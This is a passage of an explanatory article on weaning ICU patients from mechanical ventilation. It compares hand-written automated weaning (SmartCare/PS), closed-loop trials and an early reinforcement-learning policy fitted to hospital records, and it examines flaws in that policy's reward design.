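# Weaning patients from mechanical ventilation with machine learning: safety risks of learned treatment policies

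## How patients are taken off a ventilator, and what a learned policy would decide

Mechanical ventilation is breathing support from a machine. It keeps patients alive while their lungs, muscles or brain cannot sustain breathing. In invasive ventilation, the machine pushes air through a tube in the windpipe. Weaning is the gradual reduction of this support until the patient breathes without it, and extubation is the removal of the tube. A patient extubated too early may tire within hours and need the tube back, but each extra day on the machine adds to the risk of complications.

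Intensive care units keep detailed records of ventilated patients' vital signs, ventilator settings and drugs. Researchers have used such records to train machine-learning systems that recommend when to reduce support and when to extubate. The result is a learned policy, a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a recommended action. The rule is fitted to data by an algorithm rather than written by clinicians.

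### From intubation to extubation

An imaginary 64-year-old man with severe pneumonia can serve as the example. His age is the median among the 5,869 patients in the WEAN SAFE study, *Weaning from mechanical ventilation in intensive care units across 50 countries* (Pham, Heunks and colleagues, 2023). The study followed patients in 481 intensive care units, all of whom had spent at least two calendar days on a ventilator.

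On his first day, the ventilator does nearly all of his breathing. Staff set the fraction of inspired oxygen, which runs from 0.21 (room air) to 1.0 (pure oxygen). They also set the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), the pressure left in the airways at the end of each breath out. PEEP keeps the small air sacs from collapsing and is measured in centimetres of water (cmH2O). Sedative drugs help him tolerate the tube, but they also dull his consciousness and can weaken his drive to breathe. As antibiotics clear the infection, he begins to start breaths himself, and staff switch him to pressure support, in which the ventilator adds a set pressure to every breath he starts. From then on, they try to reduce the oxygen, PEEP, sedation and pressure support.

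At least once a day someone should check whether he could try breathing with little help. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a review from the University of Bologna, lists the usual criteria. His oxygen saturation should be above 90% on an inspired oxygen fraction of at most 0.4 and a PEEP of at most 8 cmH2O. He should have a stable circulation, a near-normal temperature, an adequate cough, no excess secretions and no marked build-up of acid from retained carbon dioxide. He should also be rousable without a continuous sedative infusion. The review includes the rapid shallow breathing index, the breathing rate per minute divided by the volume of each breath in litres. A rate of 24 breaths a minute at 0.4 litres each gives 60, well under the customary limit of 105. The *AARC Clinical Practice Guideline* of 2024, from the American Association for Respiratory Care, treats the index as unnecessary for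 this purpose.

Such thresholds are conventions, and the choice among them changes who counts as ready. Pham and colleagues called a patient eligible for weaning at an inspired oxygen fraction below 0.5 and a PEEP below 10, with little or no drug support for blood pressure and no paralysing drugs. They deliberately left out consciousness, partly because staff can change sedation. Suppose that on day three the man has good oxygen levels but is deeply sedated. He is not ready by the Bologna criteria, but he is by those of Pham and colleagues, and his weaning counts as delayed once a day has passed without an attempt.

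When he passes the screen, he has a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT), a supervised test in which he breathes with little or no support, usually for 30 minutes to two hours. Staff either leave him on the ventilator with low pressure support or disconnect him and attach a T-piece, an open connector that supplies oxygen but no pressure. He fails the trial if his blood pressure or heart rhythm becomes unstable, his breathing becomes fast and laboured, his blood gases worsen, or he becomes agitated or confused.

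Clinicians have long argued over whether a T-piece or pressure support makes the better breathing test. Trials have not shown that a T-piece catches more of the patients who will fail extubation, even though it more closely reproduces the work of breathing afterwards. *How should spontaneous breathing trials be performed* (Thille and Hernández, 2025) reviews a trial of 1,153 patients that compared 30 minutes of pressure support with two hours on a T-piece. More patients in the pressure-support group came off the ventilator after the first test and stayed off for 72 hours, and the reintubation rates were the same. Another trial, in 969 patients at high risk of failure, also found quicker extubation with pressure support and no significant difference in reintubation. Pressure support is the easier test, and it seems to hold back fewer patients who would have managed without the ventilator.

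Passing an SBT shows that the man can breathe without the machine, but he may still need the tube, which also keeps his airway open and lets staff suction out mucus. *Diagnostic accuracy of tests for assessing readiness for liberation from mechanical ventilation*, a 2026 overview of systematic reviews, explicitly distinguishes readiness to leave the ventilator from readiness for extubation. Staff therefore judge whether he is awake enough, coughs strongly enough and has few enough secretions to keep his airway clear. If the tube may have made his larynx swell, they can deflate the cuff that seals the tube against his windpipe and check whether air leaks past. Little or no leak suggests swelling, which steroids can reduce if given at least four hours before extubation. *Bridging the Gap* reports that this cuff-leak test has high specificity but only moderate sensitivity, and that it does not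 reliably predict reintubation.

A clinician then decides to extubate, and the breathing tube is removed. The outcome still depends on the treatment that follows. A patient at high risk may go straight to non-invasive ventilation, which is pressure support through a mask. Thille and Hernández think this probably affects reintubation more than the difficulty of the SBT does. "Extubated" in a patient's records can therefore refer to quite different treatments.

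### The harms of delay and of haste

Delay in taking patients off the ventilator harms them gradually. The tube impairs swallowing and the airway's defences, so bacteria reach the lungs and cause pneumonia. The diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, weakens when a machine does its work for too long. *Successful Implementation of a Nurse-Led Daily Spontaneous Awakening Trial* also lists delirium and higher costs among the effects of delay. Clinicians tend to underestimate patients' ability to breathe without the ventilator. According to *Bridging the Gap*, about half of the patients who pull out their own tubes do not need them back.

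In WEAN SAFE, patients who waited longer between becoming eligible for weaning and their first attempt had a higher risk of never weaning, even after Pham and colleagues adjusted for age, frailty and severity of illness. But the study was observational, and a doctor may postpone an attempt because of something seen at the bedside that the recorded variables don't capture. Some of the apparent harm of delay may therefore come from the illness that led the doctor to wait.

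Removing the tube too early can lead to extubation failure, meaning that the tube has to be put back soon afterward. Without positive pressure, parts of the lung can collapse and the muscles have to work harder. Breathing unassisted also strains a weak heart. A swollen larynx can block the airway, or mucus can build up if the patient's cough is weak. *Bridging the Gap* reports failure in 10 to 20% of patients who had met every criterion and passed an SBT, with mortality between 20 and 50% among those who fail. In WEAN SAFE, 499 of 3,654 extubated patients (13.7%) needed reintubation, and 29.5% of those 499 died in intensive care. It is not yet known how many of these deaths the failure itself caused. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, which runs the study, lists an analysis of this question among the approved projects on its *WEAN SAFE* page.

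Researchers count extubation failure within 48 hours, 72 hours or seven days, and the choice of window can change a study's conclusion. *Incidence and outcomes of extubation failure in mechanically ventilated patients with cirrhosis* reports that, of 1,443 patients, about 10% had failed within 48 hours and 14% within seven days. Patients with cirrhosis did clearly worse than the others over seven days (21% against 13%), but the two groups had similar failure rates at 48 hours (9% and 10%). If an algorithm were trained to avoid failures within 48 hours, these data would give it no basis for treating patients with cirrhosis more cautiously.

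Harm from taking a patient off the ventilator too early is also easier to identify in the records than harm from doing so too late. A reintubation is recorded with a time and closely follows someone's decision to extubate, but nobody records when a patient who stayed on the ventilator could have come off it.

### Current figures, guidelines and practice

In WEAN SAFE, the first attempt to separate a patient from the ventilator came a median of five days after intubation. Of all 5,869 patients, 77.1% had at least one attempt and 65.0% had weaned successfully by day 90. For an intubated patient, success meant seven days after extubation without reintubation or death, or an earlier discharge from the unit off the ventilator. Among patients with an attempt, 64.7% succeeded within a day, 10.1% took two to six days, 9.6% took a week or more, and 15.6% died or moved to another unit still on the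 ventilator. For 22.4% of patients with an attempt, it came at least five days after they first met the eligibility criteria.

These patients entered the study in 2017 and 2018, and secondary analyses are still appearing. Caldecott and colleagues published one in September 2026 that describes distinct clinical types (phenotypes) among the patients who did not wean. The label "weaning failure" therefore covers several kinds of patient, and a system trained on it would not distinguish between them.

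The main American guideline is from 2017. *Official Executive Summary of an American Thoracic Society/American College of Chest Physicians*, by Schmidt, Girard and colleagues, makes recommendations that at least 80% of the panel had to agree on. For patients ventilated for more than a day, it suggests an initial spontaneous breathing trial (SBT) with 5 to 8 cmH2O of pressure support, and protocols for keeping sedation low and identifying readiness. It suggests the cuff-leak test only for patients at high risk of airway swelling, such as those intubated for more than six days. These recommendations are all conditional, meaning many patients could reasonably want something else. The only strong recommendation is for preventive non-invasive ventilation after extubation in high-risk patients. The American Association for Respiratory Care's 2024 guideline accepts SBTs with or without pressure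 support and suggests completing them before noon.

Practice is looser than the guidelines. In WEAN SAFE, 20.5% of first attempts were direct extubations with no SBT, and 31.4% of the patients who weaned never had a formal SBT. *Comparison of Spontaneous Breathing Trials in Clinical Practice* (2025) found only moderate agreement between hospitals' protocols and the respiratory care association's four recommendations. A system that learns from one hospital's records will also learn that hospital's habits.

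A computer can check every minute whether a patient is ready to come off the ventilator, but the largest recent trial of screening frequency found no evidence that more frequent checks lead to earlier extubation. *Frequency of Screening and Spontaneous Breathing Trial Techniques* (2024), a randomised trial with 797 patients in 23 North American units, compared once-daily with more frequent screening and pressure-support with T-piece trials, in all four combinations. Neither choice made a significant difference overall to the time to successful extubation. Among patients who had pressure-support trials, however, more frequent screening lengthened the median time from 2.0 to 3.9 days. The investigators had not expected this interaction, and the confidence interval is wide, so the result may not be replicated.

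### The decisions a computer could take over

A computer could separately take over several decisions in the man's care, and a mistake would be much more dangerous in some than in others.

Lowering support is the mildest decision. If cutting pressure support from 12 to 10 cmH2O is too much for the patient, his breathing rate rises within minutes and clinicians can restore the old setting. Starting a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT) carries somewhat more risk because a failed trial tires him, but the trial is short and has an agreed stopping point. A ventilator can run one automatically by reducing its own pressure for half an hour.

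Extubation is hard to reverse, because correcting a mistake means putting the tube back in a patient who is already struggling to breathe. The decision also depends on facts that monitors do not measure, such as how strongly the patient coughs or how much mucus a nurse has suctioned since the morning. These facts may be in free-text notes or known only to the nurse.

Sedation affects all the other decisions. Pham and colleagues found that deeper sedation was associated with both a late first attempt and weaning failure. Units that follow the 2015 Japanese guidelines pair the SBT with a spontaneous awakening trial, a planned pause in sedation to see whether the patient wakes and stays calm. A dose change can take hours to have its effect, and too light a dose may leave a frightened patient pulling at the tube. The list of permitted actions also matters, because a system that can choose only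 between "extubate" and "wait" will choose "wait" every day for a deeply sedated patient, although the useful action is to reduce the sedative.

Any such system has a fairly high standard to meet, because written protocols that nurses and therapists follow already shorten ventilation. Schmidt and colleagues found that protocols had similar effects whether staff or a computer ran them. Neither reintubation nor mortality changed significantly.

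### State, action, reward and policy

The usual framework for learning such decisions is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches for the rule that earns the highest total score over a sequence of choices. The case of the man with pneumonia can illustrate the framework's four basic terms.

The *state* is what the system has on record about the patient at a given moment, such as an inspired oxygen fraction of 0.35, PEEP of 5, pressure support of 8, 22 breaths a minute, a saturation of 95%, light sedation, and day five. The algorithm cannot take anything else into account. It is also limited by how often the data are recorded. *Management and outcomes in women and men weaning from invasive mechanical ventilation* reports that the WEAN SAFE investigators collected each patient's data once a day, normally close to 10 a.m. A policy fitted to such data could not respond to a patient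 who deteriorates at 2 p.m.

An *action* is one of the system's options, such as lowering pressure support by 2 cmH2O, starting an SBT, or extubating. The *policy* π is the rule that assigns an action a to every state s, written a = π(s). A hospital's written weaning protocol is also a policy in this sense.

The *reward* is the number that the algorithm tries to maximise, added up over the patient's stay. Somebody has to choose it, and the choice decides what the policy will do. Suppose the designers subtract 1 point for each further day on the ventilator and c points for a reintubation. If staff extubate the man today, he has a 20% chance of failure; if they wait until tomorrow, 12%. The expected scores are:

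- extubate today: −0.20c
- extubate tomorrow: −1 − 0.12c

Today is the better choice as long as 0.08c is less than 1, that is, as long as c is below 12.5. With a penalty of 10 the policy extubates him now, and with a penalty of 20 it keeps him on the ventilator. The patient and the probabilities are the same in both cases. (The numbers are invented, and a real algorithm would look more than one day ahead.)

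Designers can instead use ventilator-free days, an outcome borrowed from clinical trials. It counts the days a patient spends alive and off the ventilator within a fixed period, usually 28 days, and a patient who dies within that period normally scores zero. If the man leaves the ventilator for good at the end of day seven, he scores 21. If he needs the tube again for four of the remaining days, a simple count gives 17. The measure puts delay, reintubation and death on one scale. But a patient who is alive on day 28 and has never left the ventilator scores zero, the same as one who died on day two, and few patients or families would consider those outcomes equal.

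The calculation also shows how a policy differs from a prediction. A prediction estimates how likely failure is if staff extubate the man now, which is 20%. A policy for whether to extubate him also requires his risk after another day of treatment, which is 12%, and a judgment of how bad a reintubation is compared with a day's delay. A man whose risk will still be 20% tomorrow gains nothing by waiting, while one whose risk is falling fast probably should wait, and a failure score taken today would not distinguish them.

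Much of the machine-learning work on weaning is prediction. One approved WEAN SAFE project listed by ESICM will use artificial intelligence to predict weaning and extubation success, explain delays and develop decision-support tools. Moving from prediction to decision support is difficult because records show how extubation turned out only for patients whom a clinician had already judged fit for it. A model can predict well within that group and still be badly wrong about the patients whom clinicians kept on the ventilator, and those are the patients for whom a new policy would change the decision. Researchers have nonetheless learned complete weaning policies from hospital records.

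### Advice and closed-loop control

A policy can either advise a clinician or control the ventilator directly. In an advisory, or open-loop, system, the computer displays a recommendation and a clinician carries it out or ignores it. Vizcaychipi, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *Intensive Care Weaning (iCareWean) protocol on weaning from mechanical ventilation*, planned a randomised trial comparing such a system with routine care. In closed-loop control, the machine repeatedly measures the patient and changes its own settings, with no person in between. Burns, Meade and colleagues (2009), in *Wean Earlier and Automatically with New technology (the WEAN study)*, set out to test automated weaning of this kind, in which the ventilator averages three breathing measurements at short intervals, adjusts its support to match, and conducts SBTs by itself. SmartCare/PS, a commercially available function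 of this type, follows fixed rules and does not learn from data.

When a policy only gives advice, a clinician can reject a bad recommendation before it affects the patient, but only if they have the time, information and confidence to disagree. A closed loop removes this check, but it can correct a small error within minutes, much sooner than a clinician would. It can only make changes that the machine controls. A ventilator can lower its own pressure but cannot take out a tube, so a policy for extubation can only advise clinicians.

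## SmartCare/PS, a ventilator function that weans by fixed rules

SmartCare/PS is a program in ventilators from the German manufacturer Dräger. Intensive care specialists wrote its rules in advance. It is a useful benchmark for learned policies because most of these rules are public and researchers have tested the program in randomised trials.

### From three measurements to a message on the screen

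Before a session starts, a clinician has to judge that the patient can breathe spontaneously and has a stable circulation. The clinician then enters five facts, which Burns and colleagues list in their trial protocol. Three set the limits of normal breathing: the patient's weight, any central neurological disorder, and any chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways that often raises carbon dioxide. The type of airway (a tube through the mouth or nose, or a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck) and the type of humidifier determine how low the pressure support has to go before the program tests the patient.

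The three measurements that the program averages are the breathing rate, the tidal volume (the volume of each breath) and the end-tidal carbon dioxide, which is the carbon dioxide pressure at the end of a breath out and a rough guide to the level in the blood. The program classifies the patient's breathing every two or five minutes, according to Dräger's *SmartCare PS Instructions for Use Supplement for Evita XL Sw 6.n* (2010). Burns and colleagues give these limits for normal ventilation:

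| Measurement | Normal range | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 15 to 30 per minute | up to 34 with a neurological disorder |
| Tidal volume | above 300 ml | above 250 ml if the patient weighs under 55 kg |
| End-tidal carbon dioxide | below 55 mmHg | below 65 mmHg with COPD |

Seven other categories cover breathing outside these limits. In a diagram from a short Dräger manual, a rate between 30 and 35 counts as tachypnoea (fast breathing) and a higher rate as severe tachypnoea. A rate under 15 counts as hypoventilation if the carbon dioxide is above 55 mmHg and as hyperventilation if the carbon dioxide is lower. The program has a set response to each category: it raises the pressure support, lowers it or leaves it alone.

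As an invented example, suppose the man with pneumonia weighs 80 kg and has neither diagnosis. On pressure support of 14 cmH2O he takes 22 breaths a minute of 450 ml each, and his end-tidal carbon dioxide is 41 mmHg. All three are normal, so the program lowers the support. At 10 cmH2O his rate averages 33, which is tachypnoea, so the program raises the support again. The next morning he tolerates 10 cmH2O, and the program continues lowering the support. His target is about 7 cmH2O with a tube through the mouth and a heated humidifier, but it would be about 10 with a moisture-retaining filter in place of the humidifier.

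When support reaches the target and PEEP is no higher than 5 cmH2O, the program begins an observation period of 30 minutes to two hours, which serves as a spontaneous breathing trial. If the patient's breathing stays normal throughout, the program displays a message suggesting that staff consider separating the patient from the ventilator. Although SmartCare controls pressure support in a closed loop, a physician checks whether the patient meets the criteria for extubation and makes the decision.

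Clinicians set the oxygen and PEEP themselves. They can also change the pressure support at any time, and the program continues from the new value. They can set a night rest, during which the program does not reduce support. If something interrupts the session, such as a change of ventilation mode, the ventilator continues with the last settings.

Oxygen saturation is not one of the three measurements the rules use, so Dräger recommends in its instructions that staff use a separate pulse oximeter to detect low oxygen caused by too little support. The rules also rely on the patient's own reflexes to regulate breathing. Severe COPD or neurological disease can weaken those reflexes, so Dräger asks staff to consider carefully whether to use the program in such patients and to watch them closely if they do.

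According to the short manual, a therapist who would prefer a different target pressure can enter "wrong" specifications, for example that an intubated patient has a tracheostomy. This works, but it is odd advice from a safety point of view, because anyone who later reads the settings will see the wrong airway type.

### Trials with opposite results

SmartCare shortened weaning in its first large trial, published in 2006, in which Lellouche and colleagues randomised 144 patients in five European intensive care units to SmartCare or physician-controlled weaning. *A randomised, controlled trial of conventional versus automated weaning from mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Presneill and colleagues, 2008) gives the trial's median weaning time as three days with SmartCare and five with physician-controlled weaning, and the median total time on the ventilator as 7.5 days and 12 days respectively.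 Burns and colleagues quote somewhat different medians for the same trial, but these also favour SmartCare. Dräger's short manual still cites the trial for the claim that the program can shorten ventilation by up to 33%.

Rose and colleagues could not repeat the result at the Royal Melbourne Hospital. They randomised 102 patients who had needed more than 24 hours of full ventilation, half to SmartCare and half to the unit's usual care, which followed no written weaning protocol. The median time until patients could be considered for separation from the ventilator was 20 hours with SmartCare and 8 hours with usual care, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.3). Median times to successful extubation were close, at 43 hours with SmartCare and 40 hours with usual care. Five SmartCare patients and six control patients had to be reintubated within 48 hours.

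SmartCare/PS changed the pressure support a median of 34 times per patient, compared with seven changes by nurses in the control group, but the extra changes brought no measurable benefit. Five patients in the SmartCare group and none in the control group died before successful extubation (P = 0.06). Rose and colleagues treat the two groups as similar in this respect, but the trial was too small to confirm or rule out such a difference.

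A smaller report from São Paulo was also unfavorable to SmartCare. In *Spontaneous breathing trial reduces mechanical ventilation weaning when compared with SmartCare™ ventilation*, Taniguchi, Timenetsky and colleagues (2013) gave the control group a daily screen and a spontaneous breathing trial, and extubated those who passed. This simple routine weaned patients faster than SmartCare did.

Louise Rose, who led the Melbourne trial, also led the latest Cochrane systematic review, *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025). It included 62 randomised trials with 5,052 participants, 218 of them children. The trials covered ten commercial systems and one non-commercial one, so the pooled result is not an estimate for SmartCare alone.

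The reviewers compared durations on a logarithmic scale because a few very long stays would otherwise dominate the average. Across 51 trials the mean difference was −0.28 log hours. Since e^−0.28 is about 0.76, automation reduced time on the ventilator by about 24% (95% confidence interval 18% to 30%). Cochrane's *Can automated systems reduce the time people spend on breathing machines* converts this to 1.7 days for adults. Reintubation was 27% less frequent with automation, which suggests that taking patients off the ventilator sooner did not lead to more failed extubations. Mortality hardly differed (risk ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.07). No trial reported quality of life.

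The reviewers have only moderate certainty in the shorter duration because results varied widely between trials. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, was 87%. The 24% average is therefore a rather poor guide to what one hospital should expect. An earlier edition of the review, with 21 trials, did analyze the systems separately. It found that SmartCare shortened weaning by 28% (confidence interval 7% to 49%), but found no such reduction in surgical patients or with the other systems.

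### Why usual care changes the result

The benefit measured in a trial of automated weaning depends on the care the control group receives. In the European trial, one hospital assessed control patients for extubation once a day and the others two or three times a day. If a patient becomes ready at 2 p.m. in a unit that checks only at 8 a.m., a program that detects this immediately could save him 18 hours. If an experienced nurse reassesses him every hour, the program can save at most one hour.

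The Melbourne unit was similar to that second unit. Each patient had a nurse at all times, 70% of the nurses held a postgraduate critical care qualification, and they could lower support whenever they saw fit. The patients were also easier to wean than those in Europe. They were younger, nearly half had come in after an injury, and none had COPD. Rose and colleagues think staffing and case mix together may explain why their result differed, although their trial could not separate the two.

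A Cochrane review of SmartCare alone fits this explanation less well. It found larger benefits in trials where the control group followed a written weaning protocol than in trials where it did not. If protocols improve usual care, the benefit should have been smaller in the trials that used them. But having a written protocol is a poor measure of how much attention a patient gets. The Melbourne nurses watched their patients constantly without one, while a protocol that calls for one check a day can leave a patient waiting until the next morning.

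Frequent checking may not fully explain SmartCare's benefit either, because the North American trial of screening frequency found no overall gain from screening more than once a day. SmartCare also lowers the support between checks, which a screening schedule does not do. The trials do not show which part of the program helps, and a well-staffed hospital has less reason to expect a benefit from any of it.

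### ACTiVE and automation from the first hour

The most recent large trial, ACTiVE, tested INTELLiVENT-ASV, a system that does much more than wean. It takes over almost as soon as ventilation begins, when the patient may make no breathing effort. It adjusts the volume and rate of breaths to reach a carbon dioxide target, and the oxygen and PEEP to reach a saturation target. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a critical appraisal of the trial, describes the weaning that follows, in which the system detects spontaneous breaths, reduces its support and can run an SBT of about 30 minutes. SmartCare controls only pressure support and is used only after someone has decided that the patient should wean. In ACTiVE, as with SmartCare, clinicians decided whether to extubate.

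*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports on 1,201 adults in seven Dutch and Swiss units who entered the study within an hour of starting ventilation. By day 28, the closed-loop group had a median of 16.7 ventilator-free days and the conventional group 16.3, which was not a significant difference (P = 0.23). Deaths within 28 days were also about equal, at 37.2% and 36.5%. Among survivors, ventilation lasted 3.3 days with the closed loop and 2.6 days with conventional ventilation, and the confidence interval for the difference only just reached zero.

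The closed loop seemed to keep patients out of dangerous settings. Severe lack of oxygen occurred in 16.0% of patients on it and 21.1% of the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the investigators corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. It also did better in breath-by-breath data, but these came from only 13% of patients.

ACTiVE is much larger than any single trial of SmartCare and appeared after the Cochrane reviewers had finished their search, but it does not refute their average. Its control patients had strict limits on breath size and pressure, and staff assessed them for extubation at least three times a day. The Bottom Line calls this arguably expert care and notes that units with fewer staff might gain more from automation. About a quarter of the patients had been intubated for a neurological reason, and such patients may stay on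 the ventilator because they are unconscious, however well the machine adjusts their breathing. NEJM Clinician observes that most of the earlier favourable studies were small or came from units with variable practice. Together, the results suggest that automation can substitute for close attention to the ventilator but adds little where patients already get it.

### Testing a weaning protocol on simulated patients

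A manufacturer that changes a weaning program can test it on simulated patients before trying it on real ones. The program sends a pressure setting to a computer model of the lungs, gas exchange and breathing reflexes, and the model returns a breathing rate, a tidal volume and a carbon dioxide level. The test is informative only to the extent that the model behaves like a patient. In *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (July 2026) assessed whether one such model is credible enough for a simulated trial of a SmartCare-like protocol. They did not run the trial.

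The assessment followed V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for judging computer models of medical devices, along with guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This framework starts from a *context of use*, a statement of the exact job the model will do, and doesn't require showing that the model is good in general. Here the job is the early evaluation of automated ventilator functions for adults, before any patient is involved. The planned trial would check whether the protocol keeps the three measurements in range, whether breath volumes and pressures stay safe for the lungs, how often the ventilator falls out of step with the patient, and whether the pressure setting swings up and down.

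The next step is to rate the risk of relying on the model, which has two parts:

- *Model influence* is the weight that the simulation carries in the decision. Hennigs and colleagues rate it medium, because bench tests, studies in living subjects and clinical data would also count.
- *Decision consequence* is the harm that could follow from a wrong decision. They rate it low, because the simulation involves no patient, and because later tests, ventilator alarms and clinicians would stand between an error and any harm.

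Together these give a medium-low risk, and the framework asks for evidence in proportion to it.

The low rating for consequence is open to dispute. Hennigs and colleagues describe the simulation as a moderate factor in deciding whether the protocol is safe for patients, and a wrong answer could hurt someone. The consequence stays low only if the later tests are as thorough as they would have been without a simulation. Hennigs and colleagues also present the model as an alternative to animal testing, which would remove one of the other checks. A company that used good simulated results to justify a smaller clinical study would have to rate the risk higher and supply stronger evidence. Hennigs and colleagues ask for more evidence before any decision with greater consequences.

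Hennigs and colleagues validated the model mostly against published measurements, such as how oxygen and carbon dioxide in the lungs change with the amount of air breathed. They generally accepted a result if it fell within a 90% confidence interval or had an average error of at most 10%. The closest test to real weaning used recordings from four patients on SmartCare. They fitted the model to one stretch of a patient's recording, froze its parameters and predicted a later stretch. For lung volume, the predictions explained between 81% and 98% of the variation. The weakest result came from the patient whose PEEP changed during the predicted stretch. Weaning consists of changing the settings, and four patients are too few to show how accurately the model predicts the effects of those changes.

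Hennigs and colleagues have made basic checks of their code but have not completed the systematic verification that comes before validation, so a programming error could still explain a good or a bad match. They therefore treat all their results as provisional and rule out any use in a regulatory submission until the verification is complete.

They state that the planned trial would not demonstrate clinical safety or effectiveness, and that nobody should use its results to guide a patient's care. The model has not been validated on patients outside the small sample, and bench and clinical studies would still have to follow. The simulated trial would measure volumes, pressures, rates and carbon dioxide, but not a weak cough, thick mucus or reintubation, so even a perfect result would not show whether extubation is safe.

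### What fixed rules allow and what they miss

With the table of limits, anyone can work out how SmartCare will classify a given set of readings. A safety engineer can go through the eight categories and ask in which patients each response could do harm. But people outside the company can only partly inspect the protocol. Hennigs and colleagues had to rebuild it from public descriptions and warn that the commercial version may differ. The descriptions also disagree in places. For example, Rose and colleagues give the lower limit for the breathing rate as 12 breaths a minute, while Burns and colleagues give 15.

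Explicit rules also make it easier to say when the program should not be used. Dräger can name severe COPD as a problem because the rules depend on working reflexes, and it can also give a weight range and a maximum PEEP. Tests are repeatable because the same readings and settings lead to the same response until someone changes the software. A learned policy with frozen parameters can be just as repeatable, but its testers have no short list of categories to work through, and it might give two patients with almost the same readings different recommendations for reasons that nobody wrote down.

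Because it is so simple, SmartCare does not use most of the information available to a clinician. In Melbourne, 31 of the 51 SmartCare patients were still intubated more than an hour after they had met the criteria for separation. The most common reason was a low level of consciousness, which the program does not measure. In another 14% of the group, unstable breathing repeatedly caused the program to increase support, and staff judged the patient and the program incompatible.

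The rules also do not distinguish between causes of an abnormal reading. A patient may breathe 33 times a minute because his muscles are tiring, he is frightened or mucus is blocking his tube. SmartCare raises the pressure in all three cases. This helps tiring muscles, but a frightened patient may need reassurance or a change of sedation, and a blocked tube needs suction.

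## The first weaning policy learned from hospital records

Specialists wrote SmartCare's rules by hand. In 2017, Prasad, Cheng and colleagues at Princeton University and Penn Medicine tried instead to learn a weaning policy from old patient records. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation in Intensive Care* describes a tool that would alert clinicians when a patient is ready to leave the ventilator and recommend a level of sedation. Earlier machine-learning work on weaning had predicted whether an extubation would succeed, usually from a few vital signs, but had not recommended what to do.

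The group tested the policy only on past records. The group's algorithms are now old, but later researchers copied its choice of patients and its reward formula. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (August 2026) addresses a different problem but still cites this work and a 2019 follow-up as its examples of reinforcement learning for weaning.

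### Patients, time steps and actions

The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Of its 53,423 adult admissions, 8,860 involved invasive ventilation. Prasad and colleagues removed patients who had spent 24 hours or less on the ventilator, because most of them were recovering from routine surgery and faced little risk at extubation. They also removed patients the hospital did not successfully discharge, including those who died. This left 1,800 admissions for training and 664 for testing.

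They divided each stay into ten-minute steps. Nurses record heart rate several times an hour, but blood gas tests may be hours apart, so most steps have no new value for many measurements. The group filled the gaps in 12 of the signals with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits smooth curves through scattered readings and can use one signal to help estimate another. The method used all of a patient's readings, including later ones, so its estimate of blood acidity at noon could depend on a test taken at 2 p.m., which a bedside tool would not yet have. The policy would therefore probably perform somewhat worse in use than on these records.

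The state at each step has 32 features, including age, weight, vital signs, ventilator settings, level of consciousness, current sedative doses, time on the ventilator and the number of intubations so far. The group reduced ethnicity to white or non-white and the type of admission to emergency or non-emergency.

Each of the eight actions combines a ventilator option (on or off) with one of four sedation levels for the next ten minutes. To get the four levels, the group converted six common sedatives to a single scale.

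Prasad and colleagues want to support the decision to start a spontaneous breathing trial, but the policy's actions do not include one. The policy also cannot lower the pressure support or the PEEP. For the man with pneumonia, it can recommend "on" at 10:00 and "off" at 10:10, with no intermediate step. A recommendation of "off" merges the breathing trial with the separate decision about the tube. It would be safer for a hospital to treat "off" as a prompt to run a breathing trial, but the algorithm learned its values for "off" from patients who came off the ventilator, not from patients who had a trial.

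### A reward in three parts

The reward adds up a score for vital signs, a score for being off the ventilator and a score for being on it. Its limits come from extubation guidelines at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. A patient counts as stable with a breathing rate of at most 30, a heart rate of at most 130 and an arterial pH of at least 7.3. The oxygenation criteria are a PEEP of at most 8 cmH2O, a saturation of at least 88% and an inspired oxygen fraction of at most 0.5, which is a little looser than the usual criteria for starting a breathing trial. Seven constants, C1 to C7, set the weight of each term:

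| Weight | When it applies | Effect on the reward, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | every step | adds more for each vital sign inside its range |
| C2 | every step | subtracts if a vital sign changes by more than 20% in one step |
| C3 | ventilator goes from on to off | adds |
| C4 | ventilator stays off | adds |
| C5 | ventilator is off | subtracts for each oxygenation criterion the patient fails |
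| C6 | ventilator stays on | adds |
| C7 | ventilator goes from off to on | subtracts |

The reward formula does not match its description. Prasad and colleagues describe time on the ventilator as a penalty, but C6 has a plus sign, so either C6 is meant to be negative or the sign is a misprint. They also say, both in the paper and in their conference slides, that the reward penalises failed breathing trials, but no term in the formula does so. Finally, they describe C3 as a reward for *successful* extubation, but the formula adds it whenever the ventilator goes from on to off, before anyone can know whether the patient will need the tube again.

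The C1 term has a less visible problem. For each vital sign v with limits v_min and v_max, it is

C1 × [1/(1 + e^−(v − v_min)) − 1/(1 + e^−(v − v_max)) + ½]

With limits of 60 and 130, a heart rate of 90 scores 1.5 × C1 and a heart rate of 150 scores 0.5 × C1, so the C1 term separates a normal rate from a dangerous one. But pH varies over a much narrower range. With limits of 7.3 and 7.45, a normal pH of 7.4 scores 0.537 × C1 and a pH of 7.0, a medical emergency, scores 0.536 × C1. The C2 term does not help, because a fall from 7.4 to 7.0 is a change of only 5%. Unless the group rescaled the measurements first, the vital-signs score took almost no account of pH. A clinician who read the list of vital signs would approve of it and have no reason to suspect this.

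### Fitted Q-iteration

The algorithm must learn which actions lead to high total reward using only records of what clinicians did. Prasad and colleagues first tried ordinary Q-learning, which adjusts its estimates after every recorded step, but could not tell whether the estimates had settled by the end of the 1,800 admissions. They then used fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly goes over the whole collection of steps. Each step consists of a state s, the action a that clinicians took, the reward r that followed and the next state s′, and the training set contained about 1.5 million steps.

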